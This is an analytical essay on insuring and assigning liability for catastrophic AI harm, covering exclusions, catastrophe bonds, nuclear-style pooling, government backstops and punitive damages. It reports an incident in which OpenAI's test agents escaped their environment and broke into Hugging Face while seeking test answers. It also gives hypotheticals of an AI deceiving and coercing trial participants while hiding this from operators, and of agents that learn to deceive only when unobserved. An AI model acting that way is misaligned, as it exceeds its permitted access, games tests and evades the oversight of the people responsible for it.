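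Insurers can cover thousands of houses against fire because few of them burn in the same week. Small accidents at virus laboratories are also independent, since a torn glove in one has no effect on the others. But a pandemic would produce claims on life, health and travel policies around the world while share prices fell, so the laboratory's insurer would have to pay while losing money elsewhere. AI could also cause many losses at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business use, and one fault could affect all their customers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

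A policy also has to define what counts as one loss. A policy may pay up to its limit for each event, so billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. A virus leak is a single event if anyone can trace it, but investigators at Pirbright could not tell which of only two possible sources the virus had escaped from.

Liability insurance may also fail to cover an AI accident when the company running the AI is not clearly at fault. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, explains that a victim's cyber policy may well pay for such a break-in, whether the intruder is a person or a program. The company that runs the agent may find it harder to claim, because its policy for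 professional errors will generally require a wrongful act, and it may be unclear what the company did wrong. A law that made developers strictly liable would therefore have to ensure that their policies also covered harm without fault.

Losses from terrorism and pandemics have no natural upper bound. Trout and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and $20 trillion from COVID-19. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that. A policy limit caps the loss on each policy, but an insurer might still have to pay the full limit on hundreds of policies at once.

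MMC thought reinsurers would charge about 0.2 per cent of the limit each year to cover the remotest bank losses. At that rate, $5 billion of cover would cost a virus laboratory $10 million a year. The expected payout would be only $900 if Klotz's figure for the chance of a pandemic is right, or $500,000 on Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. Few university laboratories could pay $10 million, but large AI companies could. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that these companies have the cash and are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

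### Cover that nobody priced

Many businesses that use AI are unintentionally insured against some of its failures. Their policies for general liability, cyberattacks or professional mistakes were written before AI mattered and neither include nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies and exclusions, and finds that some losses are explicitly insured, some silently covered and some excluded.

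Trout and colleagues warn that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, meaning that insurers have not charged for it and often don't know it is there. Their July 2026 study comes from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* points out that AIUC certifies and insures AI agents. The company therefore stands to gain if businesses decide that their existing cover is inadequate. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

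Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities are listed as co-authors of the study, though being listed does not mean that they endorse every claim. AIUC did not measure the 90 per cent figure itself but took it from Aon, which makes money by arranging insurance. The figure is plausible because policies that mention AI are new and small, but it is only a share, so it doesn't show how badly the unpriced losses would hurt insurers.

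Insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest of them removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI, according to the National Law Review. Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if the person suing it merely alleged that AI was involved.

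By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That is about 48 per state, so the total presumably counts the same insurer's form many times. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80 per cent of requests. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, which AIG has said it has no current plans to use. In October 2026, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

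One widely reproduced analysis makes insurers' retreat from AI risks look more complete than it is. The Geneva Association, adapting work by Aon, paired 14 AI risks with 8 kinds of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those 90 would be excluded whether or not AI was involved, since an employment policy, for example, does not cover factory fires.

### What the developers themselves can buy

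These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A law aimed at frontier developers would depend on a much smaller market. Policies written specifically for AI usually cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and Munich Re's covers up to $50 million. The largest reported cover is OpenAI's, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025 was up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is 1.5 per cent of the $20 billion that Trout thinks one company could insure commercially.

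In the documents for its share offering in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to another article in the National Law Review. Anthropic also disclosed that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents because investors may sue over anything left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but it is consistent with what insurers and brokers say about how much cover is available.

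The wording of AI policies can also leave gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a model the customer has declared in advance, and that others exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. A strict reading of the black-box exclusion could leave most frontier models without coverage.

Trout and colleagues recommend that policies for businesses using AI exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because one such failure could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Those businesses would also recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million through a fault in the model might recover only $1 million.

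The market is growing, but mainly for smaller losses. Cowbell will start selling an AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. In a study described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the insurance economist Martin Eling concludes that insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures that hit many organisations at once and extreme scenarios with little history are much harder to insure. Trout and colleagues think the largest businesses using AI could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards, which competitors have often been reluctant to do.

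### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the insurance industry might supply some of the missing capital. A catastrophe bond lets hedge funds and other large investors take on part of a disaster risk directly. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a version for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors would pay upfront, and the company would hold their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the collateral would go towards the damage. Otherwise, investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

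With a catastrophe bond, victims would not have to worry about whether an insurer could pay, because the money would already be set aside. This also makes the cover expensive, since a bond that provides $1 billion of cover ties up $1 billion, while an insurer can use the same sum to support many independent policies. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5 per cent of the cyber insurance market.

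The bond has to specify a trigger, the condition that releases the money. One option is a court award against the developer. This matches the payment to the harm the developer is legally responsible for, but a lawsuit can take years, during which the victims go unpaid and the investors don't know whether they have lost their money.

A bond can pay out faster if a measured event triggers it. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. However, an AI might help someone do $5 billion of damage without meeting that condition, and the bond would then pay nothing.

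The trigger could instead be total AI losses across the industry reaching a set amount. Nobody would have to prove whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's accident. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

To work out the price, they assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year, equivalent to losing all of it once in 50 years. They add four to six times that expected loss as compensation for taking a new and poorly understood risk:

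Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would pay a 14 per cent coupon on about $357 million of collateral or a 10 per cent coupon on $500 million. This gives Reti and Weil's range of $350 million to $500 million for initial cover. Expected losses would account for $7 million to $10 million of the $50 million, and the rest would compensate investors for the risk.

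The 2 per cent expected loss is a guess. If it were 4 per cent and the multiples stayed the same, the coupon would double and $50 million would buy half as much cover. Even $500 million, shared among five companies, is only 0.05 per cent of a trillion-dollar accident. Reti and Weil think that regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That much cover would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year at the original coupons.

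Investors also have reason to dislike AI catastrophe bonds because an AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall, so anyone who held both would lose money on both. Hurricane bonds don't have this problem because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

### What unsold bonds would reveal

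Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would also be informative, because it would suggest that an AI catastrophe was more likely than developers or regulators had assumed.

A failed sale at 14 per cent shows only that investors wanted a higher return. If they demand five times the expected loss, they must think that loss is above 2.8 per cent a year. If they demand 25 times, as investors once did for the remotest natural disasters, they may think it is as low as 0.6 per cent. They might also distrust the trigger or be unwilling to spend months studying a bond of only $70 million.

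Reti and Weil are right that a failed bond sale is evidence of high danger, but it is probably weak evidence. Suppose a new kind of bond would fail to sell 90 per cent of the time if the danger is high and 70 per cent if it is low. A regulator who initially thought high and low danger equally likely should, after a failed sale, raise the estimated chance of high danger only from 50 to 56 per cent.

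As with premiums, comparing developers would be more useful. If five developers offered identical bonds and only one failed to sell, investors would probably have a specific worry about that company. Investors who declined could also say what coupon they would have accepted. A successful sale should be interpreted just as cautiously, because a bond may sell easily if its trigger is so narrow that nobody expects the bond to pay out.

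The AIUC study, which Weil also co-authored, is more doubtful about learning from bond prices. It points out that investors know far less than developers do, and that somebody still has to pay for a risk assessment before the bond can be sold.

### When nobody will sell the required policy

Suppose a law required every frontier AI developer to carry $10 billion of liability cover, more than 30 times what OpenAI reportedly has. If the law accepted only insurance from outside companies, developers could not comply and would have to stop training new models. The objection to such a law is that it would in effect ban this work without any legislature having voted for a ban.

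Governments have deliberately cut off insurance to restrict trade. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports plummeted, according to CSIS.

An accidental ban is harder to defend, because it might begin when a bad hurricane season used up reinsurers' capital and end when the capital returned, even though AI had become no safer. CSIS also acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to leave public safety to insurers, who are not democratically accountable and mainly consider their own losses. If the law accepted captive insurers, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored, the ban would apply only to developers that could not afford to fund one.

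Insurers may be right to refuse to cover catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of an accident costing $10 billion or more is 1 in 100,000 a year. The fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100,000 a year. An insurer that believed this estimate could charge 100 times as much, and a large developer could easily pay that $10 million. If every insurer still refuses, they may not believe the estimate. Members of the public would bear the same risk without receiving any premium, so they have at least as much reason to refuse it.

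Insurers may instead refuse coverage because they lack data or capital. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market about AI in 2025 and found that their answers mostly reflected opinion rather than data. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says the standard tests of AI models are poorly suited to underwriting, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Even an insurer that accepted the 1 in 100,000 estimate might refuse to sell the $10 billion policy because a single claim could bankrupt it.

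An insurer's refusal to cover an activity can be a poor guide to whether the activity is worthwhile. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which left airlines and builders unable to meet the insurance conditions in their loans. Aircraft stayed on the ground and construction projects stopped until the government intervened, even though flying and building were still worthwhile.

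An insurer's profits depend on only some of the effects that matter to society. It loses money if a laboratory's virus escapes but gains nothing if the research leads to a vaccine. A company can pay a high premium out of the profits from a valuable product, while a university whose research benefits everyone may have no such income.

When insurers refuse to cover a developer, a regulator could look for the reason by asking for quotes on smaller policies and on other developers. If several insurers would sell $50 million of cover but none would sell $10 billion, the main problem is probably a lack of capital. If they would cover one developer but not another on the same terms, the second developer may well be more dangerous or more secretive. If nobody would sell even $1 million, the regulator would have to ask insurers what information they lack and whether having it would change their minds.

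By this test, the market in late 2026 looks short of capital and data, since insurers do sell AI developers some cover. But most of that cover appears to be for errors and lawsuits, so it is weak evidence that the same insurers would accept liability for a pandemic that AI helped to cause. Missing data also doesn't make an activity safe. If nobody can tell whether the chance of a trillion-dollar accident is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, that uncertainty is a reason for caution. When insurers refuse cover, a regulator should hear their reasons and then decide openly whether to allow the work.

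### Making cover available

The simplest remedy is to require only as much cover as insurers will sell. A $300 million requirement would be much easier to meet, but it would do little for incentives. The hypothetical $2 billion firm would bear about 15 per cent of its expected harm, up from 13 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under a $10 billion requirement. The main benefit would be that an outsider had examined the firm. Lawmakers could then raise the limit every few years as insurers gained experience, provided that insurers learned about catastrophes and not only about chatbot errors.

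Governments could pay to develop models of the risk, since a single insurer may not find this worthwhile for a handful of customers. Each year, the American government already asks insurers that cover terrorism to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, and Trout and colleagues suggest making one of these an attack that uses AI. They also suggest that governments share summary results from classified tests of whether AI models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. CSIS would start with a national database of AI incidents, which it considers the cheapest of its proposals. These measures would help with missing data but would not add any capital. If insurers shared a model that left out the accident that eventually happened, they would also all make the same mistake.

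A mutual insurer, owned by the AI developers it covers, could add some capital. Trout and colleagues propose one modelled partly on the nuclear industry's mutual. Developers understand the technology better than outside insurers do. Like the nuclear companies, they would also have a financial reason to monitor one another. The mutual could also fund safety research that no single developer would pay for.

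Five developers that each promised $2 billion could together offer $10 billion of cover. But if one caused an accident that bankrupted it, only $8 billion would be left, and the other four might struggle to raise their shares while investors were abandoning AI companies. Requiring the developers to pay in the money beforehand would solve this, but would tie up $10 billion. The developers might also agree on weak safety standards, since these would save them all money in the short run. Buying part of the cover from outside reinsurers would give someone with no stake in AI development a reason to check the standards.

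## Who answers for harm above the insured limit

When an accident does more harm than the insurance covers, the firm pays what it can and the victims bear the rest, unless the law makes somebody else pay. Governments often help after a disaster, but victims can't know in advance how much they will get. The United States makes the owners of every large nuclear reactor share the cost of an accident at any one of them, up to a cap.

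### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, supporters of nuclear power argued that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has since extended the act to 2065. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | Amount | When the owners pay |
|---|---|---|
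| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | Premiums every year |
| About $158 million from each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | After the accident, in instalments |
| A 5 per cent surcharge on the reactor payments | $0.8 billion | After the accident, if claims may exceed the first two tiers |
| Total | $16.3 billion | |

The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires reactor owners to carry as much private insurance as insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". The amount therefore depends on what the market can supply, not on how much harm a reactor could do. Above $16.3 billion, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

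Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. The site's insurer pays $500 million, and the second tier collects the other $9.5 billion from reactor owners, at $100 million per reactor. If the company that caused the accident owns only one reactor, it pays the same $100 million as any other company with one reactor. That is 1 per cent of the harm, so the second tier gives the owner little reason to prevent the accident. The owner has a much stronger reason to prevent it because it would lose the reactor and years of electricity sales. The second tier mainly gives the rest of the industry, which would pay almost all of the $9.5 billion, a reason to worry about how safely that owner runs its reactor.

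The second tier is also a promise, since nobody sets the money aside. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years, at about $2.3 billion a year. According to the NRC, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first once claims use up more than 15 per cent of the fund. Promising the money is much cheaper than keeping $15 billion in a bank account, and most companies that own a reactor can afford $24.7 million a year. But they would owe it after an accident, when their own reactors might be closed. Japan shut down all its reactors for a while after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, and an owner with a closed reactor has no electricity to sell from it. No American accident has yet cost more than the first tier covers, so the second has never been used.

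Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Fukushima, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, since the second tier could apply once for each reactor. About $42 billion of the damage would be above that limit. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of such an accident, which is uncertain. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per site each year, the cap saves the site's owner $4.2 million a year in expected damages, almost three times the average site's insurance premium of $1.5 million. If the chance is 1 in a million, the cap saves the owner only $42,000 a year.

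Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money, and might otherwise get less or wait longer. Trout adds that a firm's assets limit what it can pay anyway, so a cap well above those assets, together with compulsory insurance, improves on ordinary liability. This argument is good for a company worth $2 billion but weaker for one worth $50 billion, which could pay for a $30 billion accident yet under the act owes only about $166 million for each reactor it owns.

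Firms can also avoid the second tier by designing reactors below 100 megawatts, which are exempt. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, applied for approval of a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Such a plant could produce 462 megawatts and still need no more than $74 million of insurance. The federal government would pay for harm above the insured amount, up to the $560 million limit on liability for reactors of that size.

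Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the act as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so it matters less if the owner doesn't bear the cost of the worst accidents. He says nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to have a financial reason to find out. Trout takes the act as a model and wants a cap, partly because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive.

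### Making rival AI firms pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes something close to the second tier for AI. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. American states already do this with insurers. When an insurer goes bankrupt, a guaranty association collects money from the others to pay its policyholders.

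Suppose the hypothetical $2 billion firm, with its $10 billion policy, does $50 billion of harm. The firm and its insurer pay $12 billion, and four rivals owe the remaining $38 billion. Friedman would divide that $38 billion in proportion to each rival's riskiness, so a rival with 40 per cent of the group's total riskiness would owe $15.2 billion and one with 10 per cent would owe $3.8 billion.

If that accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the rivals together expect to lose $38 million a year from it, while the firm expects to lose $2 million besides its premium. A $10 million safety system that halved the chance would cut the rivals' expected annual loss by $19 million, so they would gain by buying it for the firm, although each would prefer the others to pay. Friedman hopes that developers would share safety tools, since a tool that makes a competitor safer would also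 reduce their own expected losses.

Under shared liability, a firm could become less careful if it expects others to pay. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would owe nothing until the firm had spent everything it had. He also considers collecting from rivals sooner, because a bankrupt firm might lose its safety researchers or sell its technology to a more reckless buyer. In that case, the firm would have to repay its rivals over time and might lose access to government grants.

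The formula for riskiness is a bigger weakness. Friedman suggests basing it on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but a developer can't lower any of them by taking more care. The government's old indemnity fee for nuclear plants had the same fault, because it depended on a plant's maximum power output and not on its owner's care.

The proposal depends on whether companies can find out how careful their competitors are and do anything about it. The best evidence that they can is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors come from the industry and whose warnings helped remove two executives. Trout attributes its success to peer pressure, the knowledge that one accident could turn the public against every plant, and the constant threat of stricter regulation. The last two could apply to AI. But AI developers have more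 reason for secrecy than nuclear companies, which gain little by hiding how they run their equipment from companies in other states. An AI developer's methods are much of what it has to sell, so it would be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers look at its unreleased models.

Even the developer may not know what its systems are doing. OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. Google or Anthropic could hardly have noticed before OpenAI did, but they might have been able to check beforehand whether OpenAI isolated its test systems properly and whether anybody was watching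 the logs. An outside auditor that all the developers trusted could do the same without passing secrets between them.

Rivals would also need some power over a careless firm. The nuclear institute's warnings mattered because a company's board and the regulator acted on them. Under shared liability alone, four developers could know that a fifth was reckless and be unable to stop it, yet still owe its debts. Friedman expects them to negotiate safety agreements, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary, or to form mutual insurers that give better terms to safer members. He points out that large American law firms compete fiercely and still insure one another. But claims against lawyers are common enough for a mutual to learn which firms are careless, and a reckless AI developer could refuse to join. The law would have to give the other developers a right to inspect it and provide a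 regulator that would act on what they found.

Sharing liability would also leave most of a trillion-dollar loss unpaid. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes his proposal, Weil estimates that making several parties jointly liable would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold. The firm and its insurer can pay $12 billion, so even a tenfold increase would cover only $120 billion, or 12 per cent of the loss.

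### A government backstop

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers were excluding terrorism from their policies, the US government agreed to share the largest losses. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and each pays a deductible before the government contributes. If an insurer's deductible is $1 billion, the government pays 80 per cent of everything above it, and an attack costs the insurer's customers $11 billion, then the insurer pays $3 billion and the government pays $8 billion. The government charges no premium for this, but it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on insurance policies.

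The programme stops at $100 billion of losses a year. Weil notes that Congress could change this limit for AI, and it would need to be much higher to cover the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 160 times the limit.

Trout argues that governments are financially exposed to disasters even without such a programme, because they can't credibly promise to refuse to help victims or to let a critical industry collapse. If taxpayers will pay anyway, it's better to say so in advance and charge for it. A known backstop also makes private insurance easier to buy. Trout would give the scheme an expiry date, or make private firms take on more of the risk over time, so that it doesn't outlive its purpose.

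However, a free backstop does not make the insured firm more careful. This matters less for terrorism than for AI, because the owner of an office tower has little influence over whether anybody attacks it, while an AI developer has a great deal of influence over whether its system causes a disaster. If the government promised to pay, free of charge, the $990 billion that the invented firm's trillion-dollar accident would leave uninsured, the firm's potential victims would get cover worth $9.9 million a year, but the firm would still save only $60,000 a year by halving the risk.

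A government that promises to pay for harm can also penalize the companies it covers. The US government covers all liability of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion, and fines them for breaking safety rules. Employees who break the rules knowingly and wilfully can face criminal charges. These penalties put some pressure on contractors before any accident happens, but officials have to know which rules to write.

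Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccines, isn't clearly a public good. Supporters of AI would reply that cheaper medicine and faster science benefit everyone. Weil would pay for these benefits directly, through grants and prizes, because free protection from liability rewards dangerous projects as much as useful ones.

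### Damages for near misses

A court can't collect a trillion dollars from a bankrupt firm, but it may be able to collect a smaller sum from a firm that narrowly avoided a catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the harm it did. American law usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

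Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average:

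0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would get $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would then have paid for both the harm it did to the participants and the risk it imposed on everyone else.

Not every injury is a sign of a possible catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil therefore proposes a formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

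S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total loss the firm can be made to pay for in the ordinary way. E_P measures how far preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also prevent a catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that chance by only 10 per cent. E_A is the average of E_P over all the injuries.

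Suppose N is $100 million and ten people have each lost $1 million. The system deceived five of them, a kind of failure that scores 1, and sent the other five wrong bills, which scores 0.2. The average score is 0.6. Each deceived person would get about $16.7 million in punitive damages and each person with a wrong bill would get about $3.3 million, for a total of $100 million.

The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The hypothetical firm's trillion-dollar accident has expected damages of $10 million a year. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award must be to cost the firm that much on average.

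| Chance of a near miss each year | Award needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion |

The firm could pay the first two awards itself. It could pay the third only if its $10 billion policy covered punitive damages, which some American states do not let insurers pay. Nobody would pay the fourth in full. With $2 billion of its own and no insurance, the firm can face the right incentive only if near misses are at least 500 times as common as the catastrophe. If it has a policy that covers punitive damages, that minimum falls to 83 times.

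Weil's description of the formula is somewhat unclear about how he would handle this. He defines C_T as the expected loss, which makes awards larger when near misses are rare, but then suggests that juries could use the actual loss. In that case the total award is always N, and a firm that expects a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss would expect to pay a tenth of the expected harm.

Weil accepts that the approach fails if near misses are unlikely, or if developers think they are. He also wants compulsory insurance, partly because an insurer may take the possibility of a near miss more seriously than the developer's managers do. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he says that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion. He would treat harm above that as uninsurable unless a developer could show that it had bought more cover.

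### Lawyers, juries and noise

Trout objects that nobody has used punitive damages in this way and that doing so might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Weil agrees that the legal barriers are formidable. The award in his clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. He argues that state courts have the power to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but he thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. Courts could not make this change for AI alone, and they can't announce a rule before a case arrives. Damages affect a developer's decision to deploy a system only if the developer expects them beforehand, so a law passed in advance would work much better.

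Trout also expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be improvised and to vary widely between cases. In the August 2024 essay, which replies to other critics, Weil argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if officials never write it down. A jury would at least have seen how the system failed. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers regulation because it avoids guessing, but damages depend more on the exact estimate than regulation does. A rule that developers must isolate dangerous systems makes sense whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but the damages would be ten times higher at the first figure.

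In the interview with Filan, Weil says juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This is true only if developers can pay the large awards. When they can't, inaccurate juries make the judgment-proof problem worse. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but half of juries would award nothing and half would award $4 billion. A developer with $12 billion pays $2 billion on average. A developer with $2 billion goes bankrupt half the time and pays $1 billion on average, half of what it should.

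Hanson, an economist, had earlier suggested a formula that would leave juries less discretion. Damages would rise with the number of items a case matched on a list of ways AI might kill everyone. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and thinks juries would still have to decide, for example, whether a partly self-improving system counted as self-improving. He would welcome a better formula with numbers that are easier to estimate.

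Trout also worries that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making safer systems. Trout prefers a government programme that would charge a fee before each training run, so that developers would know the price in advance and couldn't argue their way out of it after an accident. Weil thinks nobody can yet judge before deployment how dangerous a particular system is, and that a tax on all large models would treat careful and careless developers alike. Both are probably right about the other's proposal, since the fee would rest on poor information and a jury, though better informed, may never get a case to decide.

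### Whether the same precautions prevent both

These schemes would matter less if preventing insurable accidents also prevented uninsurable ones. Weil thinks it largely does. In his 2026 essay, he argues that protecting the model from theft, containing it during testing and closely monitoring AI agents reduce both kinds of harm. His example is the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's data. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The agents reached five customers' datasets, a database, internal credentials and some stores of source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered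 any software it released.

The damage seems to have been small enough for OpenAI to pay for easily. Weil argues that the failures behind it, weakened safeguards and a breached test environment, would also lead to the worst disasters. The argument is convincing for this incident. An agent with a worse goal could have escaped by the same route, and an insurer that made OpenAI close that route to avoid another claim would have made both escapes less likely.

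The case also shows how hard it would be to set damages for a near miss. If a jury thought the same lapse had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the punitive damages would be $1 billion, but if it thought the chance was 1 in a million, they would be $1 million. The agents' harmless aim suggests the lower figure, while OpenAI's failure to notice them suggests the higher one.

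One incident can't show that most precautions against ordinary claims also reduce catastrophic risk, and some don't. A developer can reduce ordinary claims by stopping its chatbot from defaming people, inventing legal cases or copying novels, but none of this would prevent an AI-assisted pandemic. A clause that limits what customers can sue for reduces claims without preventing any harm.

Other precautions mainly guard against catastrophes. Training a model to refuse to explain how to make a virus more contagious will rarely save its developer from an ordinary lawsuit. Delaying a more powerful model until researchers understand it better could cost billions in lost sales and might not prevent any small claims. Keeping out a foreign government's hackers takes far more security than most insurable losses would justify, and Weil doubts that companies can provide it without government help.

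Publishing a model can also increase danger in ways for which no court would hold the publisher liable. Weil describes a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system causes a disaster. Meta would have contributed to the disaster but could not plausibly be held liable for it, so this risk would give an insurer no reason to discourage Meta from publishing.

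The most worrying precautions are those that hide a problem. Suppose a developer finds that its agents sometimes deceive customers, and trains them until the complaints stop. The agents may have become honest, or they may have learned to deceive only when nobody is likely to notice. Either outcome lowers the premium. In the replies to his summary, Weil acknowledges that liability could push companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe. He would rely on the E_P term in his formula to prevent this, so a jury would have to know how closely the warning shots and the catastrophe are connected.

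Even when the overlap is complete, an insured firm will spend too little on precautions. The invented firm would spend only about $2.5 million a year to halve the chance of both its accidents, although society would gain $7.5 million. If the precaution still halved the chance of the smaller accident but reduced the chance of the trillion-dollar one by only 10 per cent, society would gain $3.5 million and the firm would still spend about $2.5 million. The firm therefore has almost no reason to prefer the precaution that works better against the larger accident.

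### When nobody is left to pay

If an accident killed everyone, there would be no plaintiff, court or insurer. The nuclear industry's second tier, shared liability among AI firms and a government backstop would all fail, because they collect or pay money after the accident. A catastrophe bond raises the money beforehand, but nobody would be left to receive it. An insurer could add human extinction to a policy at no charge because it would never receive a claim, so the premium includes nothing for this risk, however likely it is.

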